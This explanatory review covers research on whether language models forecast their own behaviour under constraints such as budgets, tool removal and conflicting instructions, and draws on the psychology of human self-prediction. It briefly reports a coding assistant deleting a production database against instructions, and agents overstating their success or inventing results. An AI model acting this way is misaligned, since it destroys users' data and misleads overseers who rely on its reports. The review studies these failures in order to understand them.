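# Whether language models accurately predict their own behaviour under deployment constraints

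## What does it mean for a model to predict its own behaviour?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people can ask them what they would do, for instance, in a job they have not yet started. A self-prediction is a model's forecast of what it will do, or how often, in a described situation. It is one kind of self-report, which is any statement a model makes about itself. Unlike with many self-reports, an observer can check a self-prediction by putting the model in the situation and seeing whether the forecast was right.

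### Agents and the constraints on them

Many of the forecasts that developers care about concern agents, which are language models that act over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine, a code runner or a shop's order database. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next step. A run is one complete attempt at a task. The business that deploys an agent usually gives it a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes anything the user types. The system prompt, user messages, tool results and the agent's earlier steps must all fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how models behave, counts an agent's tool calls and logged steps as behaviour alongside its final output.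 Besides the final output, a self-prediction can therefore concern the steps an agent takes, such as whether it will search before answering or ask before deleting a file.

A deployment constraint is a feature of the setting that limits or redirects what a model does. Some constraints limit resources, such as a cap on tokens, a full context window or a fixed sum of money. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) studies agents that pay for tools under a hard budget. Its method adds a separate model that simulates the outcomes of upcoming tool calls, so that the agent can look ahead before it spends. This design therefore treats keeping to a budget as a problem of predicting the agent's own behaviour.

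Other constraints limit the tools a model can use. In an experiment in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), researchers took a translation tool away from agents and counted which tools they called instead. The agent built on Sarvam-M redirected about half of its translation calls to search, while the one built on Qwen3-235B ended up making more than half of all its calls to a summarising tool. Because the agents turned to different tools, a forecast that was right for one would have been wrong for the other.

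Instructions can also conflict. In a mild case from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct Anthropic intends for Claude, an airline's system prompt forbids any discussion of current weather and a customer asks about the weather. In harder cases, no response can comply with every instruction. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on sets of requirements that no text could satisfy together, such as avoiding the letter "r" while solving an ordering puzzle whose items all contain it. When two requirements contradicted each other directly, the models tended to keep the harder one and drop the simpler. When many requirements competed, the models dropped the hardest first. Predicting which instruction a model will drop therefore requires knowing whether two instructions directly contradict each other or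 many compete at once.

These kinds of constraint overlap in practice. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines how requiring an agent to answer in a fixed format can suppress its tool calls, so a format rule can also limit tool use.

### Why developers want self-predictions

The main reason to ask a model to predict its own behaviour is the cost of testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter. Coverage is lowest for long interactions that involve tools or several parties, which are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. A developer who cannot run the test may rely on the model's own account of what it would do.

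Users have a smaller version of the same problem. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) begin *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* with a software engineer who is about to hand a faulty login service to a coding agent and wants to know how likely it is to succeed. The estimate is most useful before the run, while she can still do the job herself. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that trustworthy confidence lets people decide whether to act on an agent's work, verify it or do the task themselves. In one of the failures they cite, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

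Anthropic has made accurate self-prediction an aim for its models. Its constitution's list of "broadly safe" behaviours includes, under honesty and transparency, trying to "accurately predict your own behaviors when asked to do so". The company also names limited self-knowledge among the likely causes of unsafe AI behaviour. It concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. Anthropic has another reason to want good forecasts, because it prefers cultivating judgement in Claude to having it follow fixed rules, though it grants that rules can make a model's actions more predictable and testable. When a model acts on judgement, an outsider has no written rule to consult and has to test the model or ask it.

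### Conduct, success, values and internal states

A model can be asked to predict its own conduct, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with MMLU, a large collection of exam questions sorted by subject. For each subject, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pushback, then asked the model for the rate. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0% for every subject, although its measured rate varied by subject.

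Predicting success differs from predicting behaviour because success also depends on the task and the agent's ability. An agent could describe its next twenty steps perfectly and still misjudge whether they will repair a login service. Some of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied succeeded 22% of the time but predicted a 77% success rate.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a task can be done, whether the agent completes it, and whether the agent stops once it has recognised that it should. In one example, the agent is asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. On 64 tasks with a built-in blocker, the agent identified the blocker in 54 but met the full standard in only 26. That standard also required the agent to formally abandon the task, for the right reason and without inventing a result, so the gap does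 not only reflect failures to act on what it knew. Even so, the results show that when an agent says "this cannot be done", it is judging the task, and the statement is a poor guide to whether the agent will stop.

Statements of value are even less specific. "Honesty matters more than pleasing the user" expresses a priority but gives no rate, so it is compatible with almost any pattern of behaviour. A model's statements about its own rules may also fail to reflect changes in its behaviour. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) further trained models to leave certain ingredients out of recipes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while the score for reporting the rules fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The drop was specific to listing the rules on request, and other measures suggested that the models had not lost access to them altogether.

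A report of an internal state describes what is happening inside the model as it produces an answer. To test such reports, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a pattern associated with a known concept, such as text in capital letters, to the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, then asked the model whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, would have changed had the internal state been different, and could not have been inferred from the model's own earlier output. He also requires that the model in some sense register the state before putting it into words.

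A self-prediction only has to be accurate. A model could predict its behaviour well without introspection, using a log of its past runs or general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

### What counts as a correct forecast

Language models behave somewhat randomly, so the same agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) therefore treats an AI system as a random mapping from question to answer, and focuses on the probability that a single answer is acceptable. A model's forecast of its own behaviour likewise has to be a rate, and it is correct if it matches the rate over many runs. For example, "I would ask for confirmation first" is neither true nor false of an agent that asks in 60% of its runs.

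Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and record the share of successes, *p*. They score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. When it succeeds half the time, nobody can reliably predict whether the next run will succeed, but a forecast of a 50% chance of success is exactly right.

The measured rate is an estimate. With 20 runs and a true rate of 50%, its standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a forecast of 60% may be accurate even if the agent succeeded in only ten runs. Blandfort and Pawar account for this with a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach given the random error in the measured behaviour. They exclude cases where behaviour is too noisy, or too nearly constant, for any forecaster to rank the situations.

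Four measures recur in this research. The examples in the table are invented.

| Measure | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Whether forecasts rise and fall with measured rates across situations | Forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% against rates of 40%, 50% and 60% correlate perfectly |
| Signed bias | The average of forecast minus measured rate, which shows the direction of error | The same three forecasts have a signed bias of −30 points |
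| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 tasks given an 80% chance of success, about 80 succeed |
| Discrimination | The ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out positive | An agent states 90% before every success and 85% before every failure: perfect discrimination, bad calibration |

Correlation and signed bias suit forecasts of rates across a range of situations, while calibration and discrimination suit probabilities attached to single attempts. To compute the expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, researchers group attempts by stated confidence and average the gaps between each group's average confidence and its success rate, weighting by group size. To measure discrimination, they compare every success with every failure and calculate how often the success had the higher confidence; guessing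 gives one half. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, adopts these definitions from Rabanser and colleagues, together with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome and reflects both calibration and discrimination.

A model can be badly overconfident and still give higher confidence scores to the tasks it is more likely to complete. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks reported an average confidence of 77% but succeeded 31% of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.46, almost exactly the difference between those two figures, so nearly all the error was overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds overconfidence with three ways of eliciting confidence, and concludes that the scores help to rank cases but need correction before they can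 be read as probabilities. Someone could use such scores uncorrected to choose which three of ten finished tasks to check by hand, but not to decide whether to deploy the agent.

### Separating optimism from under-adjustment

None of these measures, taken in a single setting, shows whether a forecast allows enough for an obstacle. That takes two settings, one without the constraint and one with it. Let f₀ and f₁ be the forecasts without and with the constraint, and y₀ and y₁ the measured rates, all for something desirable such as completing a task. (For a harmful behaviour, one can use the rate of avoiding it.) The error under the constraint then splits exactly in two:

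f₁ − y₁ = (f₀ − y₀) + [(y₀ − y₁) − (f₀ − f₁)]

The term f₀ − y₀ is baseline optimism, or how far the forecast exceeds measured success without an added constraint. The term in square brackets is under-adjustment, an idea from the psychology of human self-prediction. It equals the fall in performance minus the fall in the forecast, so it is positive when the forecast falls too little and negative when the forecast falls too much.

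A hypothetical agent that fixes software bugs predicts a 90% success rate with no token limit and achieves 80%. Under a tight token limit, it predicts 85% and achieves 45%. Its error grows from 10 points to 40. The additional 30 points are due to under-adjustment, because its success rate fell by 35 points and its prediction by only 5.

A second invented agent's forecast falls from 90% to 55% under the cap, while its success rate falls from 50% to 15%. Its error under the cap is also 40 points, but it was just as overconfident without the cap, so it adjusted fully for the cap. An observer who saw only the capped runs could not tell the two agents apart, so overconfidence alone does not show that a model fails to adjust for obstacles. The 55-point gap that Kaddour and colleagues found in some agents could come from baseline optimism, under-adjustment or both.

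This difference affects how well a developer can correct later forecasts by subtracting the optimism measured in unconstrained tests. Doing so removes all of the second agent's error but only 10 points of the first agent's, leaving 30. Errors can also cancel. If a forecast falls from 90% to 40% while success falls from 60% to 40%, the forecast under the constraint is exactly right, but only because over-adjustment offset 30 points of optimism.

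The split is less informative on very hard tasks. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time without a constraint can lose at most 10 points to one, so under-adjustment can't be large, and comparisons are fairest between tasks with similar starting rates. The split also increases sampling error because it uses two measured rates. With 50 runs in each setting, the drop from 80% to 45% has a standard error of about 9 points, which is small enough to show under-adjustment of 30 points clearly, but not 10.

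No published study of a language model appears to report all four quantities for the same agent and the same constraint. Most studies report only some of them, such as forecasts and outcomes in one setting, or behaviour before and after a change. Evidence on whether models under-adjust is indirect for now.

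## Why do people allow too little for obstacles when they predict themselves?

Psychologists usually study self-prediction by asking people how likely they are to do something and later checking whether they did it. In these studies people overestimate how often they will vote, give blood, save money and finish projects on time. The most direct tests of why this happens found that people mostly did allow for the obstacles they could foresee, and went wrong by trusting their intentions too much. The tests gave little support to the idea that people overlook obstacles or play them down.

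### Starting from the intention

Koehler and Poon proposed in 2006 that people predict whether they will do something by starting from how strongly they intend to do it, because that comes to mind at once, while the probability of acting takes effort to work out. People then adjust for whatever might make the intention easier or harder to carry out, but usually by too little. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, say these influences affect the "translatability" of an intention into action. For example, a map to a clinic raises translatability, and a difficult task or a busy week lowers it.

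Koehler and Poon asked university students how strongly they intended to give blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later, and how likely they were to do so. The students' predictions followed their intentions very closely. Only 20% donated, and the donation rate rose less with strength of intention than the predictions did.

In a second study, participants estimated the chance that they would take part in a future web survey for a student's research project. Some read that their participation was crucial to the project, others that it was merely helpful. The stronger appeal raised intentions and predictions but had relatively little effect on how many people took part. A reminder just before the survey opened barely changed predictions but substantially raised participation.

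The reminder result fits the previous section's definition of under-adjustment if the lack of a reminder counts as the constraint. Without a reminder, participation fell substantially, but the forecast hardly changed.

Relying on intentions is reasonable up to a point. Prestwich et al. (2015) cite a synthesis of 422 studies, with 82,107 participants, in which intentions explained on average 28% of the variance in behaviour. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the correlation *r* is about 0.53. For a forecaster who knows only the intention, the best linear forecast is

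predicted behaviour = *r* × intention,

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Someone whose intention is two standard deviations above average should therefore expect behaviour only about one standard deviation above average. People who make their forecast as extreme as their intention are in effect setting *r* to 1. Kahneman and Tversky described this general error in 1973 and called it prediction by evaluation.

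A correlation may also overstate how much changing people's intentions would change their behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. A medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. However, Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, conclude that strong intentions predict behaviour better than weak ones and are more stable over time, so a person with a strong intention has some reason to rely on it.

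People who underestimate how much a reminder would help are unlikely to arrange one. In the experiments in Wudarzewski's *Great Expectations* (2011), participants typically benefited from a reminder but were unwilling to pay for it. They also allowed too little for delay, although delay predicted whether they came back to complete the task. *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010) makes the more general point that people neglect helpful steps within their control when they underestimate how much those steps would help.

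### Do people overlook the obstacles?

Koehler and Poon's account leaves open why the adjustment is too small. Poon and colleagues tested three hypotheses:

- **Inattention to barriers.** People could name the barriers if someone asked, but do not think of them when they make a forecast.
- **Discounting of barriers.** People think of the barriers but underestimate their effect.
- **Overweighting of intentions.** People acknowledge that barriers could stop them, yet still treat a strong intention as if it reliably led to action.

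Drawing people's attention to barriers should correct inattention, and a more realistic estimate of the barriers' effect should correct discounting. Neither would be enough to correct overweighting.

The researchers interviewed shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project, and telephoned residents of Waterloo Region in Ontario about a household project or leisure activity they hoped to complete but had not started. Both groups used a ten-point scale to rate their intention and how far two kinds of barrier might stop them: obstacles within the task, such as running out of paint, and competing demands, such as a tax return. The researchers later asked them whether they had finished.

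| | Hardware-store shoppers | Telephone respondents |
|---|---|---|
| People with a known outcome | 130 | 266 |
| Time allowed | 30 days | 3 months |
| Average predicted chance of finishing | 92% | 67% |
| Share who finished | 75% | 31% |
| Average prediction when given before rating barriers | 92% | 64% |
| Average prediction when given after rating barriers | 89% | 69% |

The last two rows cover everyone who made a prediction, including people the researchers could not reach again.

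Both groups were too optimistic, the shoppers by 17 percentage points and the telephone respondents by 36. Even among the 87 shoppers who put their chances at 100%, only 85% finished. Telephone respondents aged 40 and over were no more accurate than younger ones, overestimating by 38 points compared with 33. The telephone respondents' average prediction was 25 points lower than the shoppers', but their completion rate was 44 points lower, so they seem to have adjusted too little for a harder situation. But the groups also consisted of different people with different projects and deadlines, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one obstacle.

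The researchers varied the order of the questions to test whether people forget about barriers. If they do, those who have just rated barriers should give lower forecasts. Shoppers who rated barriers first gave forecasts 3 points lower on average, and telephone respondents who did so gave forecasts 5 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Thinking about barriers first did not significantly reduce the gap between forecast and outcome either.

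To test whether people discount barriers, the researchers asked the telephone respondents three months later how much barriers had actually affected them. If respondents had played barriers down beforehand, the later ratings should have been higher. The average rose from 5.8 to 6.0 for obstacles and from 6.3 to 6.5 for competing demands, changes too small to distinguish from chance. The earlier and later ratings correlated only modestly, at 0.23 for obstacles and 0.35 for competing demands. Respondents were about right on average about how much trouble to expect, but their individual predictions were much less accurate.

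A statistical test covered both hypotheses. If people give barriers too little weight, their barrier ratings should contain information missing from their forecasts, so a model that uses both should predict outcomes better than one that uses the forecasts alone. Adding the ratings did not significantly improve the predictions in either group. People who expected more trouble did finish less often, but they had apparently already accounted for that in their forecasts. This test could not detect an underestimate of the same size by everyone, because the fitted model corrects for a constant error, but comparing earlier and later ratings would reveal it.

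There is evidence that people overweight their intentions. Among the telephone respondents, predictions rose significantly more steeply with intention than completion did, so the people with the strongest intentions were the most overoptimistic. The evidence from the shoppers is weaker because nearly 80% of them chose the highest intention rating. Those shoppers predicted 97% and achieved 79%, while the others predicted 73% and achieved 63%. The overestimate was larger for the first group, as expected (18 points against 10), but the relation between intention and optimism was not statistically significant among the shoppers overall.

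Rating two general statements about barriers may be too weak a prompt to change people's predictions, but a more detailed prompt did not lower them either. In a third study, 266 undergraduates predicted whether they would give blood in the following eight months or so. Some first rated a detailed list of things that might prevent it, such as forgetting about the clinic, being too busy or fearing needles, and another list of things that might help. These students agreed more strongly that something might prevent them from donating, averaging 5.4 on a nine-point scale, against 4.7 among students who saw only a general statement. The lists did not lower their predictions or the weight they gave their intentions. The researchers did not check who donated, so the study does not show how wrong the predictions were.

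The people in these studies therefore allowed for the obstacles they could name, but not for the others, whose effect shows up only in how often similar intentions fail. Someone planning to paint a room may not know what will go wrong, but can still learn from the fact that only 31% of the telephone respondents finished what they had planned.

This conclusion is limited because the researchers relied on people's own reports of whether they had finished and did not vary the barriers themselves. They also acknowledge earlier findings that conflict with it. Drawing attention to obstacles has made people less optimistic about completion times, and people have failed to foresee how onlookers or a bad mood would affect their willingness to help someone. According to *Predictions on the go*, a paper on spending forecasts, mentally breaking down a prediction also makes it less optimistic. The result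 may differ partly because a spending forecast is a sum, so remembering another purchase raises the total, whereas a list of things that might prevent a blood donation doesn't show how likely any of them is.

### Plans, past experience and other people

If people overlook how often similar intentions fail, they should predict better when they consult their past. Research on the planning fallacy supports this. Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term in 1979 for the belief that one's own project will go as planned, even though one knows that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students near the end of their honours theses when they would submit. The students expected to take 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, not counting four who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their best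 estimate.

The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within their own estimate. The pessimistic estimates were less biased than the best estimates but no more accurate, missing the true date by an average of 23.2 days compared with 22.6.

The best estimates still ranked the students well, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Psychologists had already argued for taking self-predictions seriously for similar reasons. Osberg (1986) cites several reviews suggesting that people's own assessments could predict behaviour better than more traditional methods.

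Buehler and colleagues attribute the optimism to the information people use. When people plan a task, they tend to construct a story of how they will complete it, and so pay less attention to how long similar tasks have taken. Even when they remember past delays, they tend to blame outside causes that will not recur, such as a visit from the in-laws. In one experiment, the optimistic bias disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. This fits the overweighting hypothesis well, because a record of past failures reflects every obstacle that occurred, including those nobody could have listed in advance.

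Observers have no plan of their own to defend, so they may find it easier to consider what happened before. In the same paper, people predicting someone else's completion time made more use of past experience than the person doing the task, but they overestimated the time needed. *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) reports a clearer advantage for observers. Participants consistently overestimated how likely they were to act generously, but predicted other people's generosity considerably more accurately. Epley and Dunning attribute the difference partly to participants using base rates, the frequencies with which people in general act in a given way, more readily for others than for themselves.

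A large study of online forecasting suggests that observers, too, can be overly optimistic about what a person will do. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 6,150 markets in which 1,660 people asked about their own futures, for instance whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The markets were on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on yes-or-no questions and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The final prices implied that the answer would be yes 49.4% of the time, but it was yes only 45.0% of the time. Prices in markets about outside events, such as elections, were too high by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the two groups shrank to 2.2 points when the study compared markets with the same price and similar size and duration, so part of it reflects the kinds of market involved.

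The optimism emerged through trading and not from the askers' opening prices, 95% of which were the default of 50%. On the first day, other users pushed prices for outside events down by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events occur. In markets about people's own futures, they pushed prices down by only 0.8 points, except where the question named an outcome the person would not want, such as a relapse. Those outcomes were not overpriced. The optimism also appeared in markets where the person never placed a bet.

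Traders may share the person's hopes, or they may treat a stated goal as evidence because they know little else about the person. Both explanations are plausible, and the data do not establish which is right. The second fits the finding that traders who had interacted with the person before did no better than strangers. It would also help reconcile the markets with the laboratory results, because an observer who knows the person's plan but not their history is in much the same position as the planner.

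The researchers had no separate forecast from the person concerned to compare with the market price, so the markets do not show that observers are worse forecasters than that person. The 4.4-point excess is also much smaller than the 17 and 36 points that Poon and colleagues found, although the goals and the people were different. Bettors used play money, and the researchers did not preregister their analyses.

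The person had information that the crowd lacked. Their own bets accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual answer, compared with 9% for people who had opened markets about outside events. Nearly half of the person's contribution came on the last day. A statistical correction for the crowd's optimism, based on earlier markets, improved the Brier score of later forecasts by only 1.5%. Most of the shortfall in accuracy arose because the forecasts distinguished poorly between goals people would reach and goals they would miss, and subtracting an average error cannot fix that.

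### From people to models

Each of the three hypotheses has a counterpart in a language model. Suppose a token limit lowers a coding agent's success rate by 35 points. Under inattention, the agent would ignore the limit in its forecast until the question drew attention to it. Under discounting, it would take the limit into account but expect a drop of perhaps 5 points. Under overweighting, it might estimate the drop correctly when asked about it separately, yet still give a forecast that mostly reflected what it was trying to do. In all three cases the forecast would fall too little, so a positive figure for under-adjustment is not enough to identify the cause. Telling the three apart requires further tests of the kind Poon and colleagues ran.

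Existing results on models can be hard to assign to one hypothesis. For example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pushback. It could have overweighted its aim of holding firm, if it has that aim, or it could equally have discounted the pressure a user can exert.

The comparison with people is also loose, partly because people who commit the planning fallacy neglect past experience that they have, while a model in a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier runs unless a developer supplies one. A model's forecast may therefore ignore past failures simply because the model lacks the information.

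Asking people to predict their behaviour can also change it. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reviews evidence that people often become more likely to do something after predicting whether they will. If that happened to the shoppers and telephone respondents, their forecasts were even further from what they would have done without the interview. With a model, researchers can avoid this problem by asking for the forecast in one conversation and measuring behaviour in another, as long as nothing carries over between them.

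The analogy is weakest on intention. Poon and colleagues also had to rely on what people said, but they could show that stated intentions differed from forecasts. Among the shoppers, forecasts correlated with completion at 0.36 and intentions at only 0.22, a significant difference. A model's "intention" has no agreed measure apart from the model's own statements. If a model reports that it fully intends to ask before deleting a file and also predicts that it will always ask, the forecast may give too much weight to an intention, or both statements may repeat what the model has learned about how an assistant should behave. The model's conduct cannot be used to measure its intention, because conduct is what the forecast is supposed to predict.

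## Can a model predict its own answer to a single prompt?

In the simplest case, a model predicts its answer to one prompt, with no tools, no budget and no events between the prediction and the answer. Even then, current models predict only somewhat better than simple guessing rules, and the best models make elementary mistakes. Researchers also disagree about whether a model has any information about its own answers that a similar model lacks.

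### Asking about a hypothetical answer

Early studies had mixed results. In 2023, Angelica Chen and colleagues found that models could not predict what they would say in hypothetical situations. Lindsey recounts that Laine and colleagues later found that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, could predict their own outputs somewhat well. But when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, every model they tested was barely better than chance at predicting which rule it would follow.

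Binder, Chua and colleagues got clearer results in *Looking Inward* (2024) by fine-tuning models for the task, which means training them further on examples of it. Their method works as follows:

1. Describe a prompt to the model and ask for a property of the answer it would give, such as the second character.
2. Give the model the prompt itself and record that property of its real answer.
3. Fine-tune the model on many such questions with their correct answers, then compare its predictions with its real answers on new prompts.
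4. Fine-tune a second model on the same facts about the first model, and check whether it predicts the first model equally well.

The researchers ask for a property of the answer, like its second character, because a model asked for the whole answer could answer the prompt instead of predicting. To name the second character directly, the model must either work out the answer without writing it down or rely on a habit, such as starting most answers with "The".

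The second model is the outside observer. If it has studied the same record and still predicts worse, the first model may be using information the record does not contain. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and concluded that models have privileged access to their own behaviour.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones it tested and later researchers have questioned what the comparison shows. The models also needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of being able to predict their own answers. According to Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, such training had not been shown to carry over to very different kinds of question.

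### Is the advantage more than similarity?

A second model may predict the first model's answers less accurately simply because the two models differ. Suppose model A predicts its own answers correctly 50% of the time, and model B predicts A's answers correctly 35% of the time. If a near-copy of A also predicts A's answers correctly 50% of the time, A has no special access to itself, and B's lower score only reflects how much B differs from A.

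Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models. Some were almost identical, such as versions of the OLMo model that differed only in the random values from which training began. In one experiment, the researchers used pairs of sentences that were nearly the same except that one was grammatical and the other was not. They measured each model's preference directly, from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

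direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the models which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, using eight wordings. For every pair of models, they correlated one model's stated preferences with the preferences implied by the other's probabilities. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than its similarity to other models would predict.

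The researchers found no such effect. A model's statements about grammar did not match its own probabilities statistically significantly better than they matched those of a near-copy or another model from the same family. The match was significantly worse only with unrelated models. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, led to the same conclusion.

This result does not refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to predict themselves. They also asked about sentences, not about the models. A model can correctly say that a sentence is ungrammatical without trying to predict what it would write, so a mismatch between its answer and its own probabilities is not necessarily a failed self-prediction.

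Lindsey concludes from the dispute that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, and that they owe this to privileged access to the abstractions they have learned. Lindsey adds that the results do not show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information. Lindsey therefore agrees with Song and colleagues that a model's similarity to itself helps it predict itself, and their disagreement is partly over whether to call this privileged access. That distinction matters little to a developer who only needs an accurate forecast.

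The evidence is mixed on whether a model predicts its own behaviour more accurately than another model does. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict how likely a change to a prompt was to alter an answer. A stronger Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself did, but they found an advantage for self-prediction when they compared Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether the behaviour is its own, so a developer may sometimes get a more accurate prediction from a stronger model.

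### Mistakes by recent models

Zeng and colleagues also built a benchmark with nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, and used it to compare 18 models. A model has to predict things such as its accuracy, how often a feature will appear in its answers, or whether an edit to the prompt will change its answer. The examples come from maths, coding, safety and fairness datasets.

Raw accuracy on such questions can mislead. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is 95% accurate. The researchers therefore measure how much better a model predicts than a simple rule based only on the model's overall pattern of behaviour, such as its most common outcome. Models generally beat the rule but were far from perfect. When predicting whether an edit would change their answers, some small and mid-sized models scored higher on this measure than several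 leading ones.

In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, 623. The researchers then added a short misleading statement to the prompt. Both models had predicted that their answers would not change, but GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a programming problem would use at least one function from a list of built-in functions. Only one of five samples did. If the true chance were 92%, a result this low would occur in only about one in 5,000 sets of five samples.

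The arithmetic example resembles under-adjustment, because the model's behaviour changed but its forecast did not. However, the researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures, and the misleading statement is not a limit on resources or tools. The benchmark's yes-or-no score also counts a missed change and a false alarm as equal errors, so it does not show whether models generally expect too little change.

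### Forecasting a conclusion before reasoning

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Predicting the final answer is harder than predicting an immediate one, because the reasoning might lead to a different answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem as one of four tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Range of scores, ten models |
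|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Name a particular word of the answer it is about to give | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Forecast its choice after step-by-step reasoning | 54–70% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Identify which of several similar questions produced a text it wrote | 36–61% |
| Clues | Write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 91–99% |

Only word prediction and the dilemmas require a forecast. The paper does not define the dilemma score, so 70% may not mean that seven in ten forecasts were right.

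The researchers generated 750 dilemmas, each with two options, such as protecting a friend or reporting what the friend did. They kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most strongly. For each dilemma, they collected three sets of probabilities for the two options:

- **The reasoned choice, *p*.** The model reasons step by step and then gives its probabilities, which the researchers average over ten runs.
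- **The forecast, *p′*.** The model learns that it will soon have to reason through the dilemma, and predicts its conclusion without doing so.
- **The gut answer, *p\**.** The model gives its probabilities at once, with no mention of future reasoning.

They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

The sum covers both options and is zero when the two sets are identical. If a model can predict the answer its reasoning will lead to, KL(*p* ‖ *p′*) should be smaller than KL(*p* ‖ *p\**). For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 it was much smaller on average, so the forecasts weren't just repeats of the gut answers.

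Naphade and colleagues say this definitively shows that models have access to their long-term behaviour, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that asking a model for a forecast makes it more cautious. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 60% and 40% after reasoning, but 95% and 5% when it answers without reasoning. A forecast of 50% for each option contains no information about the model, yet it reduces the divergence from 0.56 to 0.02, because the measure heavily penalises misplaced confidence.

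The other explanation is that asking for a forecast makes the model consider the dilemma more thoroughly. The researchers found that when Qwen3-32B was forecasting, its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one, was more spread out at one late stage of processing. Copying this pattern into a run that produced a gut answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two responses. The researchers conjecture that the spread leads to a broader analysis, much as written reasoning would. If so, the forecast may be accurate because the model has partly solved the dilemma rather than because it knows how it tends to reason.

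Across the four tasks, models also predicted their own behaviour better than other models did on average (*p* = 0.021), without being fine-tuned to do so. Song and colleagues' objection still applies to this comparison, because the average includes models very unlike the one they are predicting. A stricter test would have compared each model's predictions of itself with the most similar model's predictions of it, for example by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4o Mini, which were both in the set.

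Another experiment suggests that ordinary training can produce some ability to self-predict. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. Afterwards, the model could often say what its first or second word would be, although the training had included no such questions. It had apparently learned to link each question with a word, and could use that link both to answer the question and to predict how its answer would begin.

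### Acting on an anticipated answer

A model may produce a plausible self-description because its training data contains many similar ones. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem by testing whether models can use knowledge of their own answers without having to describe it.

In the Second Chance Game, a model gets a multiple-choice or short-answer question it has answered before. The prompt says its earlier answer was wrong and tells it to choose a different one, but doesn't show the earlier answer. To comply reliably, the model has to predict what it would normally say and avoid it.

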